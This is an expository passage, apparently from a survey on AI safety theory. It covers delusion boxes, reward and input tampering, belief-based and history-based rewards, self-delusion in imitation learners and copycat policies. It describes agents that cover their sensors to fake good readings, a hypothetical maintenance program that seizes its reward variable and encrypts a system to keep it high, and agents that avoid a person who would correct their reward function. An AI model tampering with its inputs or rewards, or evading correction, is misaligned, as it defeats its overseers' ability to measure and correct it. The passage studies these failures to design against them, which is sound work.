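An agent whose utility ignores its beliefs about the room, like the reward-seeking agent, can still tamper even when those beliefs are accurate. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world, including the parts it cannot observe. To build that model correctly, the agent has to know which observations it produced itself, so the calculation must include its actions too.

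He arrived at this by thinking about his own motives. He wants his dogs to be happy. He cannot observe them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Watching a film does not interfere with this, because he knows the film is make-believe and does not use it to revise his beliefs about the dogs.

### From a history to a utility

The first step is to find the program that best explains the history. The programs in Ring and Orseau's setting are deterministic, but Hibbard allows a program to include chance, so one program can describe a camera that sometimes errs. The agent's model is

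λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is the prior probability of program q and P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h.

Suppose a history contains the observations 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does, produces them with probability 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. A program that simulates a fair coin produces them with probability 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so the agent adopts it. The agent would switch to the first program after about 90 observations in the same proportions.

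The second step is to calculate utility from the hidden variables of the chosen program, q₀ = λ(h). If z is one possible history of those variables, then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · U(h, z).

U(h, z) is the utility the agent would assign if it knew that the hidden history was z. The agent doesn't know z, so it averages over the possible hidden histories. In the camera example, U could be 1 if the room is good and 0 if it is bad. The utility of a history h is then the probability that the room is good, which is 0.5 after (cover, "good") and 0.9 after (leave, "good").

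The designer has to write U before the agent has learned a model, and so before there are any variables for U to refer to. Hibbard proposes writing a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. If the agent should look after John Smith's health, for example, the designer might supply his name, address and some photographs. Until time step M, the agent follows a separate training utility that rewards it for learning about its environment, and then it switches to U.

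### A world with three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step,

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

Xor returns true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Each value of s therefore moves to r one step later and to v one step after that.

The agent has two observations, o and p, which normally show the variables s and v. Its action has four parts, a, b, c and d. If b is true, the delusion box makes o show c and p show d, so the agent can choose what it observes. The remaining part, a, is a guess at the environment variable that neither observation shows, which is r in the correct model. The designer sets the utility to 1 when a equals that variable and 0 otherwise.

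The agent must first infer that r exists. While b is false, the two observations usually run through a repeating sequence of seven pairs. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so something else must keep track of the position in the sequence. If the agent overwrites both observations for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes as if there had been no interruption, so the position must be stored outside the observations. Hibbard argues that the shortest model with this behaviour has three hidden variables. He wrote a program that searched 1,458 candidates, and only the rules above fitted.

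He claims only that the agent is very likely to learn this model. If the 1 percent reversals of s happened to fall on steps when a was true, the agent might wrongly conclude that a caused them. Also, no known algorithm always finds the most probable program, so a real agent would have to use a good approximation.

### Why the agent leaves its observations alone

Hibbard's Proposition 3 states that an agent with this model and this utility will not set b to true. The utility of a history is the probability that the guess a is right, so the agent does best when it can estimate r accurately. Its model includes the rule that setting b to true replaces s and v with c and d. The agent chooses c and d itself, so observing them would give it no information about the world. It therefore expects that setting b to true would lead to worse estimates of r and less utility.

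Hibbard gives no figures for the loss, but they follow from his equations. Since r is the previous value of s, an agent that saw s at the last step knows r for certain. If it overwrote that observation, it has to predict s from earlier values, and its guess is right with probability 0.99. This probability falls to 0.96 after seven overwritten steps in a row and 0.72 after seventy, and it approaches 0.5 because the agent cannot see when the random reversals happen. Overwriting brings no compensating gain, since the values of o and p add nothing to the utility.

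The agent's actions do not affect s, r or v. Apart from the guess, they matter to the utility only because the agent has learned that some of them block its view. Hibbard concludes that if the utility could not depend on actions, an agent evaluating a plan could not account for its own inability to observe.

In his second example, a variable s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent observes s unless it overwrites the observation, and it earns 1 whenever the guess it made one step earlier matches the current s. By observing s, it can guess right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. If it always overwrites the observation, its average drops to 0.5.

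Now suppose the utility calculation still receives the guesses but no longer the actions that overwrite observations. It treats every observation as a true reading of the world. The agent still accounts for the effects of overwriting when it plans. The results below are worked out from Hibbard's two examples and do not appear in his paper.

| Example | Does the utility calculation receive the overwriting actions? | Long-run utility per step, observing | Long-run utility per step, overwriting |
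|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| First | No | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Yes | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Second | No | 0.875 | 1 |

In the first example, when the actions are hidden, overwriting no longer lowers the agent's score, but it doesn't raise it either, because an honest agent already earns the maximum. In the second, the agent gains by overwriting, because it can guess "true", write "true" into its next observation, and receive full credit at every step. Hiding actions from the calculation therefore leaves the agent unaware of its blindness and can also create an incentive to tamper that was not there before, as it did in the camera calculation.

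Even with the actions included, the second example rules out less than Hibbard's wording suggests. The agent needs to see s only once every four steps, just after s may have changed. It loses nothing by overwriting the other three observations, so the argument shows only that the agent will not keep overwriting every observation.

Hibbard says that his result does not contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents have utilities defined only from observations. That description doesn't quite fit their prediction-seeking agent, which uses its actions to make the predictions it is scored on and still uses the delusion box. Hibbard's agents avoid the box because they use the record of actions to infer the state of the world and then score that state.

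### Where the two steps fall short

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid the box. His general reason is that an agent must sharpen the probabilities in the utility formula to maximise utility, and so must keep observing. This holds in both examples because both reward correct guesses, but it does not hold for every utility he allows. If the utility is the probability that the room is good, the agent is indifferent to covering the lens, as in the camera calculation, unless it can act on what it sees. An agent that could repair the room, but with some penalty for doing so, would want to look first to avoid an unnecessary repair.

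The formula does exclude one troublesome case from the previous section, an agent that counts its task as done once its belief in a good room reaches 0.4. Hibbard's U assigns utility to states of the world, and the agent averages over those states, so U can't add a bonus when a belief reaches a certain level.

A more practical limit is that the description must match the learned model. In the first example, the model might contain two unobserved variables, or none, and the agent would then fail or keep exploring to find a match. Designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write such a description. Hibbard thinks this would be a problem for any utility function, and that designers of agents for the physical world will usually know enough to write a usable one.

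If the 0.99 in the first example were 1, the world would be deterministic, and an agent that had learned the rules and seen where it was in the sequence could predict r forever. It would then neither gain nor lose anything by overwriting its observations, so it would have no reason to avoid doing so. But if it did overwrite them, it would not discover if its model was wrong.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

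Everitt and colleagues call Hibbard's idea a creative solution to the delusion box problem, but note that he shows it working only in specific cases. They ask instead whether a suitable reward function exists for a given task. A history-based reward function takes the full sequence of actions and observations as input. According to their Claim 7, if a deterministic policy (a rule that fixes one action for each possible history) can reliably do the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering.

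A history contains all of the agent's actions and observations, so a reward function computed from the history can depend on whether the agent has followed a particular policy at every step. The designer chooses a policy that does the task and gives reward only while the agent follows it. An agent that departs from the policy to tamper with its observations loses the reward, however good those observations look.

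In the grid world with the fake diamonds, the reward function gives a reward only if the agent moves one step up, then moves right, and then stops. This sequence pushes the real diamond into the goal area. Visiting the square that adds fake diamonds breaks the sequence, so the agent gets no reward even if its view is full of diamonds.

The claim is weaker than it may sound, because anyone who could write this reward function could write the policy and would not need to train an agent. Everitt and colleagues call the solution "perhaps impractical" for this reason. A useful reward function would recognise whether the task is complete and leave the agent to find out how to complete it efficiently. This brings back the original problem, that completion is difficult to recognise when the agent can influence the link between the world and the observations.

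The condition in the claim can also fail. If the diamond could start anywhere, a policy would need observations that show where it is. In the camera example, the action "repair" always works, so a reward function could assign reward for it without using the camera. If repairs sometimes failed and only the camera could reveal the failure, no policy could do the task reliably unless the camera was informative.

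Claim 7 depends on the history including the agent's actions. A reward function computed only from the sequence of observations could still enforce the policy if no other behaviour would produce the same sequence. But an agent that could write its own observations could produce the expected sequence without doing the task.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Because the whole history is a large input for a reward function, Everitt and colleagues consider using the agent's belief state instead, an idea they attribute to Hibbard. The belief state is a summary of the history that the agent uses to predict what it will observe next. It might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, like the one in the office robot's state estimator, or the internal values of a neural network. A belief state contains no information that the history lacks, so history-based rewards can express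 every task that belief-based rewards can. The advantage of belief-based rewards is that the agent has already worked out what its history implies.

With fake diamonds in the agent's view, the reward function would use the agent's belief about where the real diamonds are instead of counting the ones it sees. For this to work, the belief state has to track the real diamonds, and training the agent to predict its observations does not guarantee that. In this grid, the belief state does track them because the fakes can disappear. An agent that tries to add a fifth fake clears all of them, and its view then shows the grid as it is. To predict that view, the agent has to remember where the real diamonds are. If the fakes were permanent, real diamonds would stop affecting the agent's observations, and an agent trained only to predict observations would have no reason to track them.

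The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly. Suppose the world has two possible states and the agent is 90 percent confident of the first. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second, even though the world had not changed. Tampering could cause the switch, but so could further training.

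An agent that foresees this effect may have a reason to keep its predictive model as it is. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to preserve or change its model if it plans as though it will keep using the present one, even though it may not. This result requires a fixed reward function and a predictive model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. Planning this way keeps the format of the agent's beliefs stable, so designers could in principle learn to read them, but it doesn't show them how. The reporter in the diamond vault example also has to read beliefs, and an agent could still exploit a reward function that misread some of them.

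Belief-based rewards are more general than Hibbard's formula because the reward can be any function of the belief. A designer could therefore recreate the agent that is satisfied with a belief of 0.4 and avoids evidence that might lower it. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which requires a high degree of belief and so gives the agent a reason to produce evidence.

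### Separate sensors

The results so far assume that the agent and its reward function receive the same observations. This restrains an agent that needs accurate information to earn reward later. Suppose the camera agent first earns 1 for a "good" reading, and then earns a bonus B if it correctly states the condition of the room, which somebody checks in person. With the lens open it expects 0.5 from the reading and guesses the room correctly with probability 0.9. With the lens covered it is sure of the first reward, but it has to guess at random:

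open: 0.5 + 0.9B

covered: 1 + 0.5B

The agent leaves the lens open if B is greater than 1.25. Suppose instead that the reward function and the agent have separate cameras. If the agent covers only the reward function's camera, it expects 1 + 0.9B, which is more than the 0.5 + 0.9B it expects from leaving both uncovered, whatever the value of B. The information is still valuable, but the agent can now tamper without losing it.

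Everitt and colleagues trace the difference to a causal path from an observation, through the agent's later actions, to its later rewards. The input from a separate sensor is not on that path. Such a sensor might be more secure because the agent's own mistakes would not affect it, but only if the agent cannot reach it.

### Judging plans by the present utility function

A different remedy concerns which utility function the agent uses to judge its plans. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed observation-utility agents as an alternative to reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner predicts the rewards it will receive. An observation-utility agent predicts its future actions and observations, then applies its present utility function to that prediction. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, set the two side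 by side:

reward signal: Σₖ γᵏ · rₖ

present reward function: Σₖ γᵏ · Rₜ(a₁o₁ … aₖoₖ)

Here γ is the discount for delay, rₖ is the reward received at step k, and Rₜ is the agent's reward function at the time of planning, t.

They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical program that maintains computer systems. While inspecting the memory of a suspicious process, the program finds a variable that matches its own reward almost perfectly, and discovers that changing the variable raises the reward far beyond the normal range. It then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower the number again. Under the first formula this is an excellent plan, because the future values of rₖ are enormous. The second formula doesn't contain rₖ, so the program would apply its present reward function to a future in which the system is encrypted and unusable, and would give it a low score.

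The second formula still contains the observations, so a delusion box can raise its value. A goal-seeking agent whose goal is three "good" readings in a row covers the lens to get them, even though it judges its plans by its present utility function. Judging by the present function protects against tampering with the reward signal or the reward function, but whether it protects against tampering with the input depends on which outcomes that function assigns high utility. Dewey's utility functions can take actions as input, so a designer could assign a utility of 0 to (cover, "good").

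The definition of an observation-utility agent does not require the designer to do so. Dewey points out that any agent can be written in this form by giving a utility of 1 to histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken. Claim 7 uses much the same construction. Because any agent can be written this way, calling something an observation-utility agent gives no information about how it behaves.

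The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that utilities of this kind still depend only on what the agent can see, not on what is actually happening outside it. This is true of Hibbard's utility and of every history-based or belief-based reward, since an agent can calculate only from its history. But such an agent will not necessarily tamper with its input. The agent in Hibbard's first example has a utility that depends only on its history, and it declines to overwrite its observations because the history includes the action of overwriting.

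Dewey also allows the agent to be unsure which utility function is right. The agent assigns each candidate function a probability based on its history and maximises the probability-weighted average. Suppose one candidate counts "good" readings and the other counts whether the room is good. Covering the lens scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while a repair that always works scores 0.9 and 1. The agent repairs the room unless its probability for the first candidate is above about 0.83, so moderate doubt that the readings are what matters can prevent tampering.

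This makes the agent's evidence about its own goal important, and the agent's actions can affect that evidence. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that treats the intended reward function as a fixed but unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under their assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but they note that forcefully interrogating the user could also make the feedback more informative.

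An agent that judges plans by its present utility function may also protect that function when it is wrong. In another version of the diamond grid, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a person on one of the squares will correct it if the agent passes. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. An agent that judges by its present function, and foresees that changing the function would change its later actions, avoids the person and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent that ignores how such a change would affect its later actions neither avoids the person nor changes the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds.

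Hibbard's Proposition 4 supports the prediction that an agent will keep its utility function. An agent that looks ahead in this way and changes itself only for a strict improvement never replaces its utility function, because it judges the change by its present function. The proof assumes a constant rate of discounting and an environment that cannot read or rewrite the agent's program. If others can read the program, the agent might gain by changing it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced system might alter its own utility function to cooperate or bargain better. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same exception for reward functions that others can inspect.

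## When an agent's own action should not count as evidence

Hibbard's agents need the record of their actions to know when they have blocked their own view. But an agent that learned about the world by watching somebody else act can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. It differs from using a delusion box because the sensors work properly and the agent gains nothing from the mistake.

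The paper opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food chatbot. The chatbot claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu has tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. In a language model's training text, a person who names a dish has usually read the menu, so the statement is evidence of what it offers. The chatbot's own statement is only a guess, but the model reads it back as if an informed person had written it.

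### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Let θ be the box that holds the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. A model of the expert's behaviour then has three parts:

P(θ) = 0.5 for each box

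P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0

The model works well as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 before the expert chooses. Once the expert chooses box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts what the expert will find.

A problem arises when the model has to choose a box itself without knowing θ. It imitates the expert by sampling from its own prediction, so it picks at random. If it then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

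The mistake comes from conditioning on the action, which treats the action as evidence about its causes. The alternative is intervening, which treats the action as set from outside and so as evidence only about its effects. The notation do(a) marks an action treated in this way. After the agent has opened a box, the two methods give different beliefs about θ:

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

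intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Treating the action as an intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose box a if the prize were in box θ. That term belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the box, but not when the model chose it at random, because the random choice did not depend on where the prize was. The action still enters the calculation through the last term, because what the agent finds depends on which box it opened.

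A third option is to hide the action from the calculation altogether. Ortega and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their definitions. An agent that picks a box at random finds the prize half the time, whichever box holds it, so finding the prize favours neither box. The table shows the belief that the prize is in box 1 after the agent has picked that box.

| Treatment of the action | Before opening box 1 | After finding the prize | After finding the frog |
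|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | 1 | undefined, since the model gave this result a probability of 0 |
| Intervening | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Omitting the action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Omitting the action prevents the false certainty, but the agent also learns nothing from the result. If someone closed the boxes and let the agent choose again, it would still be guessing, whereas an agent that had treated its action as an intervention would know where the prize was. An action-blind subsystem can do a little better if it knows the agent's habits. If the agent picked box 1 80 percent of the time, finding the prize would raise the subsystem's belief that the prize was in box 1 to 0.8.

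In the camera example, the agent can err in either direction. Suppose it learned from a caretaker who knew the state of the room and covered the lens only when the room was bad. The agent, knowing nothing about the room, covers the lens and sees "good". If it conditions on its action, it becomes certain that the room is bad. If its epistemic subsystem can't see the action and assumes an open lens, it believes that the room is good with probability 0.9. If it treats its action as an intervention, it stays at 0.5, which is right because neither its arbitrary choice nor the picture provides any information about the room. The agent can avoid self-delusion by keeping the action in the record and discounting it only as evidence about its causes.

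### What intervening requires

Intervening requires knowing what causes what. Suppose that, instead of an expert finding the prize, an assistant hides it in whichever box someone reaches for first. The records would look the same as before, with each box chosen half the time and the prize always in the chosen box. But now reaching for box 1 causes the prize to be there, so an agent that reaches for box 1 should be certain of finding it. Ortega and colleagues show that intervening also gives this answer, as long as the model puts the action before the placement of the prize. A learner cannot tell from the records alone whether the expert or the assistant produced them.

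Dropping P(a | θ) also assumes that the agent chose without information about θ. This assumption might fail for the straw agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe. If its instrumental subsystem had information about the room that its epistemic subsystem lacked, its decision to repair the room would be evidence that the room had been bad. An epistemic subsystem that treated every action as an intervention would ignore that evidence.

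Many designs avoid self-delusion without a special step. Ortega and colleagues point out that in control theory and reinforcement learning, the model does not assign probabilities to the agent's actions. An action only selects which probabilities to use for the next observation, so the intervening formula follows automatically. AIXI works this way. Joint AIXI, which also predicts actions, shifts its beliefs each time it acts. A language model is closer to joint AIXI, because it predicts a single stream of words that includes its own.

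### When the result is noisy

In the prize-or-frog problem, the delusion ends as soon as the agent looks inside the box. It lasts longer when each result is only weak evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An imperfect expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

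With these numbers, a false belief can reinforce itself. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the model should divide its odds on arm 3 against any other arm by 3. But a model that conditions on its own choice also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. The odds therefore double despite the loss. A win would multiply them by 18 instead of the correct 3.

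Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, one run settled on the best arm and two settled on wrong ones. In one of these, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. With intervening, the model tried more arms at first, and in all three runs it pulled the best arm at least 8 times in the last 10. These runs illustrate the difference between the methods, but three per method are too few to test it. The model's choices are also more decisive than the stated rule would suggest, since a model that sampled from its prediction of this expert would pull even an arm it was certain about only 60 percent of the time.

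An agent that samples from the prediction is in effect guessing which arm is best, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, and then doing what the expert would do if the guess were right. This method, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions when the agent treats its past actions as interventions.

### Training a model to make the distinction

A designer who has written down the probabilities can drop P(a | θ). A neural network trained to continue sequences has no separate term to drop, so it has to learn the right behaviour from training. Ortega and colleagues propose a method that uses two error signals and requires access to an expert.

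Each training episode starts with a hidden θ that the expert sees and the model does not. At each turn, the model predicts the expert's action, samples its own action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same position, and the model receives a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to that action. This penalty is the counterfactual signal, because the expert did not actually take the action. The procedure then discards the expert's action and records the model's own action in the history. When the observation arrives, the model receives a similar penalty, the factual signal, for the probability it gave to that observation.

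The prize-or-frog problem shows why this works. In the expert's records, every opened box holds the prize, so a model trained on them learns to predict a prize with certainty. In the new training episodes, the model opens boxes at random and finds the prize only half the time, so it learns to predict 0.5. If a second round follows with the same boxes, the model learns from the expert's answers to return to a box that held the prize and to switch boxes after finding the frog, which requires remembering which box it opened.

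The general proof also relies on the fact that the probability of the model's own action depends on its history but not on θ. That probability can therefore be taken outside the sum over θ, which leaves the expert's probabilities with all past actions treated as interventions. The proof assumes that training succeeds and that the network is flexible enough to represent the answer.

An older method called DAgger also asks an expert what to do in situations that the learner has reached. It aims to stop small errors from leading the learner into unfamiliar situations, and the benefit shrinks if the learner can already predict the expert exactly. Ortega and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback becomes necessary when the expert knows something hidden from the learner, because neither more data nor a larger network removes the bias.

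A designer with only recordings has a harder problem. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Substituting a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because in that recording the prize was in box 2. The problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called it an open problem and said a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts might be.

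*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests using recordings first and interaction later. The model learns the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from recordings, which takes a lot of data, and then loses its delusion through a cheaper period of training online. The paper measures the delusion as the divergence between the actions of a policy that sees the hidden state s and those of a model that does not:

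λ = D(p(a | s) ‖ p(a))

In the prize-or-frog problem, the informed policy gives the right box a probability of 1 and the uninformed model gives it 0.5, so λ is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the expert chose without using hidden information, λ would be 0 and there would be no delusion to remove.

### The brain's copy of its commands

Ortega and colleagues compare their proposal to a mechanism in the brain. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efferent copy, to the sensory system. The sensory system can then account for the intended movement and avoid mistaking its effects for events in the outside world. This is one hypothesis for why people can't tickle themselves.

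In the terms used for artificial agents, the sensory system is action-informed. It uses a copy of the motor command to recognize a sensation on the skin as self-caused, so it doesn't infer that somebody else is there. Without the copy, it would be more likely to make that mistake. The analogy supports recording an action but discounting it as evidence. However, it concerns sensations that follow a movement, whereas the prize-or-frog error occurs before the box is open.

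### Policies that copy their last action

Some experiments have nevertheless found that a learner does better with less information about past actions. Most come from imitation learning research between 2018 and 2021 and concern policies trained by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to output the action an expert took in the same situation. These experiments change the input to the part that chooses actions, not the input to a separate epistemic subsystem.

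The problem arises because experts seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the expert at every step except the one where the light turns green and the expert drives off. It does very well on recorded driving, but if it controlled the car, it would never move off. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the error is low there too.

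de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, came close to a direct test of hiding past actions. They trained identical networks on identical demonstrations of five simple control tasks and video games. One version received the previous action as part of its input. In the other, random noise took its place or, in the games, the number showing it was absent from the screen. Without the previous action, performance approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the policies needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In the game Pong, the policy that saw its previous action predicted the expert's moves better and played worse.

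De Haan and colleagues propose a more selective remedy than hiding actions everywhere. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the environment and keep the one that earns the most reward. On two of the tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the on-screen number that showed the previous action.

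The best-known driving result is in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). They trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested them at eight new locations. One version of the overhead view included a trail of the car's own past positions, which reveals much about its past actions. Removing the trail made the policy worse at predicting the expert's recorded choices, but it drove 86 percent further between interventions by the game's own driver. Collisions fell from 6.49 to 3.38 per 100 metres, though they varied widely between runs. Adding a road map also made the driving somewhat worse, so past actions did not explain all of the harm from extra inputs. Wang and colleagues expected the trail to be very useful to a system that planned ahead or used reinforcement learning.

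Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, used partial hiding in a system that drove a real car for the self-driving company Waymo. They worried that the network would learn to stop at a stop sign only if its recent motion showed it already slowing down. An expert's slowing is a sign that the expert has seen something, but a network that waits for itself to slow down will never stop. They therefore removed the past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current one. The final system responded correctly in simulation when they added or removed stop signs, but every version they tested used this training method, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

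Sometimes the policy needs the misleading input. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports that simulated cars stopped too often and had trouble restarting, because a stationary car in the training data almost always stayed stationary. But the network could not learn when to accelerate or brake without speed as an input. The researchers kept that input and also trained the network to predict speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to rely on visible causes such as traffic lights.

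### Removing only the excess

Wen and colleagues measured the harm from removing too much information. They hid the velocities of six simulated robots, so a single observation showed each joint's position but not its motion. Two successive observations reveal the motion, but they also let the network infer its previous action, which it isn't given. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that imitators commonly recover past actions this way, so deleting the action record may not be enough to stop them from copying those actions.

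The researchers therefore removed the information inside the network. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make this difficult. In the selective version, the second network also receives the current action, so the policy learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already provide. Both methods also limit how much information the features carry overall. The table gives the average reward over five training runs.

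| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, removing everything about the last action | Two, removing only the excess | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 1629 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 322 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 607 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1310 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 795 | 1250 | 1336 |

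On five of the six tasks, dropping the earlier observation gave a lower average than keeping it. Selective removal beat plain imitation from two observations on all six, and did clearly better than full removal on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Part of the gain comes from the general limit on information, which alone raised the reward on HalfCheetah to 1260. Wen and colleagues say their method had not yet significantly improved results in experiments with camera images.

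Copying and self-delusion both make an agent repeat itself, but they have different causes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the setting de Haan and colleagues studied as one where the learner can observe everything the expert responds to but doesn't know which parts matter. The copycat car can see the traffic light but has learned to ignore it, so it would improve if training made it use the light. In the prize-or-frog problem, the model has nothing to observe until it opens a box. The robot experiments therefore support limiting how much a policy relies on its last action, but they are not direct evidence about self-delusion.

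### Language models that read their own output

A chatbot's context mixes the user's words with the model's own. Suppose the user writes the first and third words of a sentence and the model writes the second. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, the model should treat the user's words, but not its own, as evidence about what the user means or knows. It should still read its own word, because the user's third word may be a reply to it. Since either party might write any given word, the model would have to learn how to treat each word both when the user writes it and when the model does. Whether the model counts its own word as evidence matters little when the user's words make the meaning clear, and more when they are ambiguous.

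*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related fault called self-conditioning, in which a language model makes more errors when its earlier errors are in its context. In the test, the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total over a long series of simple steps. Gemma3 12B continued correctly for longer when it was shown only its most recent turns. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not establish, is that the model takes its own mistakes as evidence that it is continuing the work of what Ortega and colleagues would call a careless author.

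Asking the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the earlier results, Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters showed self-conditioning regardless of size, but not when they reasoned before answering. This suggests a model can sometimes learn to discount its past errors while still seeing them.

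Hiding past turns works only if the task does not depend on anything in them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* uses a task in which the model keeps a counter by writing it down at every step and reading it back, so hiding the model's last output would remove the count.

Agents that use language models to carry out long tasks also tend to repeat themselves. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model trying to open a mechanical puzzle kept returning to the same sequence of joints, and often ran out of moves before solving it. Such an agent needs to know what it has already tried, so hiding its actions seems likely to make the repetition worse. But *DeLoop* (2026) found that loops persisted even when agents received summaries designed to preserve their past actions. It instead finds places where an agent repeated an action and later escaped from the loop, and trains the agent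 to prefer the action that got it out.

Training on a model's own output can also strengthen the habit. Ortega and colleagues warned that retraining a language model on text it had generated would only confirm its own biases. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports something similar in programming agents. In some attempts, the student models spent long stretches reading files in small pieces. Training on these attempts severely reduced performance, even though the researchers had kept only attempts whose final code passed every test. This happened even when the student had produced only part of the attempt. The researchers therefore discarded any attempt with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

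## Designs that keep a predictor from steering what it predicts

An agent gains nothing by mistaking its own action for evidence, but a predictor can gain by influencing events. People and machines act on forecasts, so a forecast can come true because it changed what they did. The straw agent's instrumental subsystem covered the lens to fool the epistemic subsystem. In the cases below, the instrumental subsystem still covers the lens, but the epistemic subsystem benefits.

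Hiding the agent's actions from the predictor could make it less able to exploit the effects of its forecasts, but this depends on whether the predictor has to see an action, such as covering a sensor, to benefit from it.

### Information links and control paths

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such situations with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the utility the decision-maker tries to raise, and a circle for any other variable. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at its tail directly affects the one at its head. An arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the decision-maker knows the value at the tail when it decides, and the decision can depend only on values known this way.

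In one of their examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the grade, and the program is given the school but not the applicant's race. The most accurate program may make predictions that depend on race, because it uses the school. If the university cuts this information link by hiding the school, race can no longer affect the prediction, though the program loses useful information.

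Controlling what a decision affects is a different problem. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. An agent has one if its influence on X, considered apart from everything else its decision does, changes its expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram with one decision D and a utility U allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a chain of arrows

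D → … → X → … → U.

This chain is a control path in the sense defined earlier. Without one there can be no incentive, but having one doesn't guarantee it.

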